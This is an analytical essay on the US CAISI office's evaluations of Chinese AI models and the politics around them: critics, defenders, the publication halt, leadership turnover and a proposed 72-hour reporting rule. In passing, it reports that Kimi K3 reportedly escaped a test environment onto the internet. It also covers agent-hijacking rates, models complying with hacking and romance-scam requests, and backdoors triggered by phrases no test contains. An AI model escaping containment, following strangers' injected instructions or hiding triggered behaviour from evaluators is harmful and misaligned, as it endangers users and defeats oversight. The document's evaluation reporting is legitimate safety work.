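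The same results can also be a reason to worry, although Sacks treated the lead of a few months as a reason to relax. Writing about open-weight models that month, UK AISI described the lag as time for defenders to act before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. On that view, companies have a few months to fix their systems.

Six weeks before Sacks's post, Remler had warned in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that a focus on relative position "breeds complacency and defeatism in equal measure". He argued that evaluators should measure what Chinese models can do. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, which is equally dangerous to a small company with weak defences whether the best American model succeeds seven times or never.

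Remler favours tighter export controls and investment restrictions on China, so the objection to treating evaluations as a race doesn't come only from people who think Washington treats it unfairly. CAISI could address the objection fairly easily by leading with results like the completed attack and putting the number of months further down.

### Hartford's case against the 2025 report

The developer Eric Hartford made the best-developed case that the first evaluation was political, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He mainly argues that the government presented a gift to open research as a threat, even though CAISI reported no backdoor, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models.

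He is right about the missing evidence. The Commerce Department had told CAISI to look for backdoors, and NIST's announcement doesn't mention one. A backdoor could still exist, since it might respond only to a particular phrase that no benchmark contains. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee similarly warned in a joint report that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. But the same could be true of any model, including American ones, so a suspicion that no test could remove is a poor reason to single out DeepSeek.

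NIST had not accused DeepSeek of planting a backdoor or stealing data. Hartford was responding partly to an online panic in which people claimed that the weights themselves were spying on users. He blames the government for implying this, and Lutnick's language probably contributed to that impression.

#### Local copies and DeepSeek's own service

Hartford accused NIST of deliberately blurring three situations: using DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China; using a copy hosted by another company, which requires trusting that company; and running the weights on one's own computer, which sends nothing to anyone. He invited readers to check the last of these by running a model locally and watching their network traffic.

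This is correct for a chatbot that only writes text. But many businesses want agents, and an attacker who hijacks a local agent can make it send out passwords without any involvement from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. A local copy can therefore leak data even if it contains no malicious code, and Hartford's network test would not reveal this risk unless someone attacked the agent during the test.

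A stronger version of Hartford's complaint is that NIST warned that DeepSeek's shortcomings might put consumers at risk, even though CAISI had tested local copies and not the app that most consumers use. Testing the app would also have raised questions about data stored in China. Hartford accepts that this is a real problem, but CAISI's tests didn't address it.

#### Cost, openness and motive

Hartford made mistakes of his own. He wrote that NIST claimed DeepSeek's models cost more per token, when NIST had compared the cost of reaching similar performance. He also wrote that DeepSeek had released enough for anyone to recreate its models from scratch, but that would require the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

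Hartford argues that the report would not exist if DeepSeek weren't a threat to American market share. He cites Lutnick's statement and the order in the AI Action Plan as evidence that it was "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". This is a reasonable reading of why the government ordered the work, but the motive doesn't change measured results such as the 45% hijacking rate. It could have influenced the choice of tests and reference models, so Hartford's request for more American open-weight models was a good one.

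Hartford is less convincing when he says that DeepSeek's offence was openness itself. The White House wanted the world's leading open models to be American, and the first group of recommendations in the House committees' report is headed "Build the American Alternative". Officials objected to Chinese control of a popular technology, not to free downloads. This doesn't fully answer his other question, whether "open source" would come to mean "open, but only if it is American".

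Hartford doesn't object to the government promoting American industry, as long as it is honest about doing so. The implied criticism seems fair to Lutnick's statement, but it is a poor description of the hijacking tests, which would have been worth doing even if DeepSeek were an American company.

### The case that buyers need to know

CAISI's defenders reply that it measured real risks in models that American companies were already using. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios in 2025 that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to promote Communist Party narratives, and spreading fast. He compared the situation to "Huawei on steroids," a reference to the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

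Other defenders used the results to argue for restrictions. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the evaluation would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) promoted a Just Security article noting that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The requests included hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, and comparable American models had refused nearly all of them.

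A company deciding whether to connect DeepSeek's model to its email needs to know how often the model follows instructions from strangers, and few buyers could test this properly themselves. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks. A business whose own employees use a model has little reason to care whether it would explain how to commit romance fraud, while a finding that it does is useful to fraudsters.

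Chinese AI models are only partly comparable to Huawei equipment. In their joint report, the House committee chairmen recall that American phone companies kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was affordable and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. A similar dependence on Chinese AI is plausible, since a large company may build years of software and staff training around one model. But once a company has downloaded DeepSeek's weights, DeepSeek can't switch them off, update them or monitor their use, so any leverage would come from withholding future versions.

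The chairmen's report is also in tension with Lutnick's account of the market. It finds that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption of Chinese models, and that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. In 2025 Lutnick's department had listed cost and performance among DeepSeek's weaknesses. Both claims can be true of different models at different times. But in 2026 Congress had a clearer account of why American companies were choosing these models than the 2025 announcement provided.

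### Responses from China

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly to CAISI's evaluations, so nobody with inside knowledge of the models has pointed out a wrong setting or disputed a score. Their silence isn't an admission that the results are right. DeepSeek had little to gain from drawing attention to a hijacking test, and according to Remler, it has also not responded to public evidence of its ties to the Chinese military.

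Chinese commentators have also responded to the wider American debate. In September 2026 a Chinese magazine translated Remler's report and added a hostile introduction. The business news site Huxiu republished the translation and introduction as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The introduction attributes the report to a confrontational mentality and describes the security threats in it as material for lobbying the American state to suppress China. It warns that the report doesn't represent objective facts.

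The introduction argues, without disputing any particular test, that the United States has long used widely adopted software, payment systems and satellites as weapons, for example when it restricted Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine, and that American hawks now fear losing this power to Chinese technology. This is close to Hartford's view of the motive. The introduction also concedes much of what the hawks believe, because if widely used technology gives its country of origin that kind of power, Americans have some reason to worry about depending on Chinese AI.

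### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. A letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites the article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order does not seem to be public, so what is publicly known about its scope comes from journalists' descriptions.

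Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. Officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the banned material as reports on "the capabilities of leading AI models". Neither account mentions an exemption for Chinese models or says that the halt was permanent.

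Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the *Journal*, so the pause may have been partly due to a dispute over who should do that work.

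There was also a security argument against publication. The order came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on what such a model can do might help an attacker or reveal a weakness before the developer had fixed it.

#### The reports that followed

CAISI then published assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It had finished the GLM-5.2 report on 8 July, a month after the *Journal*'s article, so this was not an older report released by oversight.

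The pause order may never have covered Chinese models, since the executive order mainly concerns models that American developers voluntarily share with the government. Alternatively, officials may have lifted the pause or allowed exceptions for reports they liked. Publishing the pause order would show which explanation is right and would have little downside for the government.

Security alone doesn't easily explain the difference. If reports on hacking ability are dangerous because criminals might read them, a report that GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits is at least as dangerous as one about Mythos Preview, because criminals can download GLM-5.2 immediately, whereas Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. The counterargument is that criminals could test GLM-5.2 themselves, so CAISI revealed little by publishing, and defenders needed the warning.

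CAISI still published some scores for American models. The GLM-5.2 report included named results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 because CAISI was using them for comparison. Six days later, the Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models, possibly because of the order, a condition set by the developers, or the British institute's preferences.

In practice, CAISI was telling the public about American models mainly when the comparison made a Chinese model look weak. This was true to some extent before June, and there is an innocent reason for it. American developers lend CAISI unreleased models under agreements and would stop if it published their secrets, while a model that anyone can download needs no such protection. But even if CAISI's private files were balanced, a reader of its published reports would find many Chinese weaknesses and hardly any American ones.

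The British institute, UK AISI, shows that more openness is possible. Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. Developers decide what goes into those documents, so CAISI may have found problems that they left out.

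### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish. The letter appears in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He mainly argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American AI. He praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and for publishing DeepSeek's vulnerabilities so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

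The GLM-5.2 report appeared 17 days later. Budd's letter may have helped, but the only evidence for that is the timing. Reports on Chinese models may have been the easiest to resume because Budd, a senator from the president's party, had just named them as a benefit.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, sent Lutnick a longer set of questions. Khanna (2026) asked:

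- why the White House had removed CAISI's leaders, why CAISI had taken down information about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports
- how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards, and to reports that the model had escaped from a third party's test environment onto the open internet
- how it would measure and reduce the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director
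- whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship

The letter was mainly about the last question. Khanna quoted the instruction in the Republican administration's own Action Plan to publish evaluations that check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing them.

CAISI's decision to drop this test counts against the view that its reports were mainly propaganda. Political censorship was the easiest subject on which to embarrass a Chinese company, and CAISI stopped publishing on it while continuing to publish on hacking. Somebody may have ordered the change for non-scientific reasons. Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September, and Lutnick doesn't appear to have given one publicly.

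Budd and Khanna both wanted CAISI to publish more, but their letters focus on what it could reveal about China. Khanna also asked in general terms why officials had blocked its reports. Neither emphasized releasing the results on American models, which the *Journal*'s story suggests worried the administration most.

### Directors, money and the White House

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. When the Commerce Department announced his replacement, Chris Fall, it told The Daily Signal that Fall had the scientific leadership to ensure "America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models" (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to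 Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

Burns came straight from Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests and uses as a standard for judging Chinese ones, so he would have had a conflict of interest as director. The department could have managed the conflict by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. If the White House removed him because it was angry with Anthropic, that is a much worse sign for CAISI's independence, because a company's political standing would then affect who runs the tests.

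Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter calls his departure a resignation in one place but says in another that the White House reportedly ousted him, so the circumstances are unclear. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The Kimi K3 assessment came out three days after the news of Fall's departure.

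It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press (AP) reported on the office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the AP story, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer had put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times that. The accounts are compatible because Transformer included half of a $10 million loan that CAISI was spending over two years.

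AP also reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". This is too broad, since CAISI published reports on Chinese models in July and September, but it is more accurate for CAISI's work on American models.

#### Informal reporting to the White House

Two former officials told AP that the office, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions but said that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI", using the administration's new term for AI.

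Critics cited by AP worry that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, hiding the faults of American models. Hartford, by contrast, thought the government was exaggerating the faults of Chinese models. An administration that wanted American companies to win could do both, but hiding faults would be harder to notice because outsiders can't check a report that was never published.

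Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Reporting to the White House might at least let it take part in decisions like the one in June, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but according to Transformer, its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president.

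The record so far supports the critics. The White House had already removed a director, and administration officials had already halted publication, before anyone reported the new arrangement. Neither step gave CAISI more influence. AP doesn't report that anyone has changed a score, and there is no sign of it in the Chinese evaluations. But a formal chain of command that outsiders can examine is the usual protection against interference, and an informal one removes that protection. If the White House wants CAISI's advice, it could ask for it in writing and let CAISI publish what isn't secret.

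Congress has considered giving CAISI firmer legal protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to other departments, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for safety. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to sideline, but it wouldn't by itself stop a cabinet secretary from deciding how its findings are presented to the press.

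### The proposal for a 72-hour deadline

Remler thinks CAISI publishes too little about Chinese models and publishes it too late. According to the report, the Commerce Department had released three assessments by 12 June 2026, all weeks or months after the models came out and after CAISI had finished the analysis. The report's first recommendation is that the department publish a national security risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

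The rule would apply to at least seven developers, including Alibaba, whose widely used Qwen models CAISI has largely ignored. It would cover new model families and significant upgrades, such as the one from R1 to R1-0528. Each assessment would have to test for hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship, none of which CAISI tested in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other departments would help design a standard set of tests, and the government would receive any classified results within 96 hours.

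A fixed rule requiring CAISI to publish the same tests for every major model would greatly help its independence. Officials could not easily hold back an inconvenient result or drop a subject without explanation. The Commerce Department would also announce in advance which developers it would cover.

The proposal also has a competitive purpose. The report says late publication cedes "the public narrative" to Chinese developers, and it criticizes the department for doing nothing to promote its findings diplomatically. It also argues that Western evaluators have exaggerated the dangers of American AI by studying little else, and notes that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. UK AISI published its study of GLM-5.2 the following month. A deadline only for evaluations of Chinese models would make CAISI's public record even more one-sided unless CAISI also published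 more about American models.

Money is another difficulty. Remler believes CAISI could do rapid evaluations if its leaders ordered them, but also asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for work on Chinese AI, which is one to two times CAISI's entire regular budget.

Three days is also very short for the kind of testing CAISI does. CAISI took 22 days to complete its GLM-5.2 assessment and another nine to publish it. Its Kimi K3 assessment took only a week, but covered only hacking. Hurried testers are more likely to miss something like the prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Remler argues that even a preliminary evaluation is better than none while companies are already adopting the model. That is probably true of a quick hijacking test, which could warn a business before it connects the model to anything important. It is less true of an estimate of how many months China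 is behind, which is less urgent.

Developers can also undermine the deadline by releasing a model's weights after its launch, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. To publish within 72 hours of those launches, CAISI would have had to use the companies' services or ask them for help. Counting the 72 hours from the release of the weights would avoid this, and publishing a short report first and a full one a month later would leave time to check the results.
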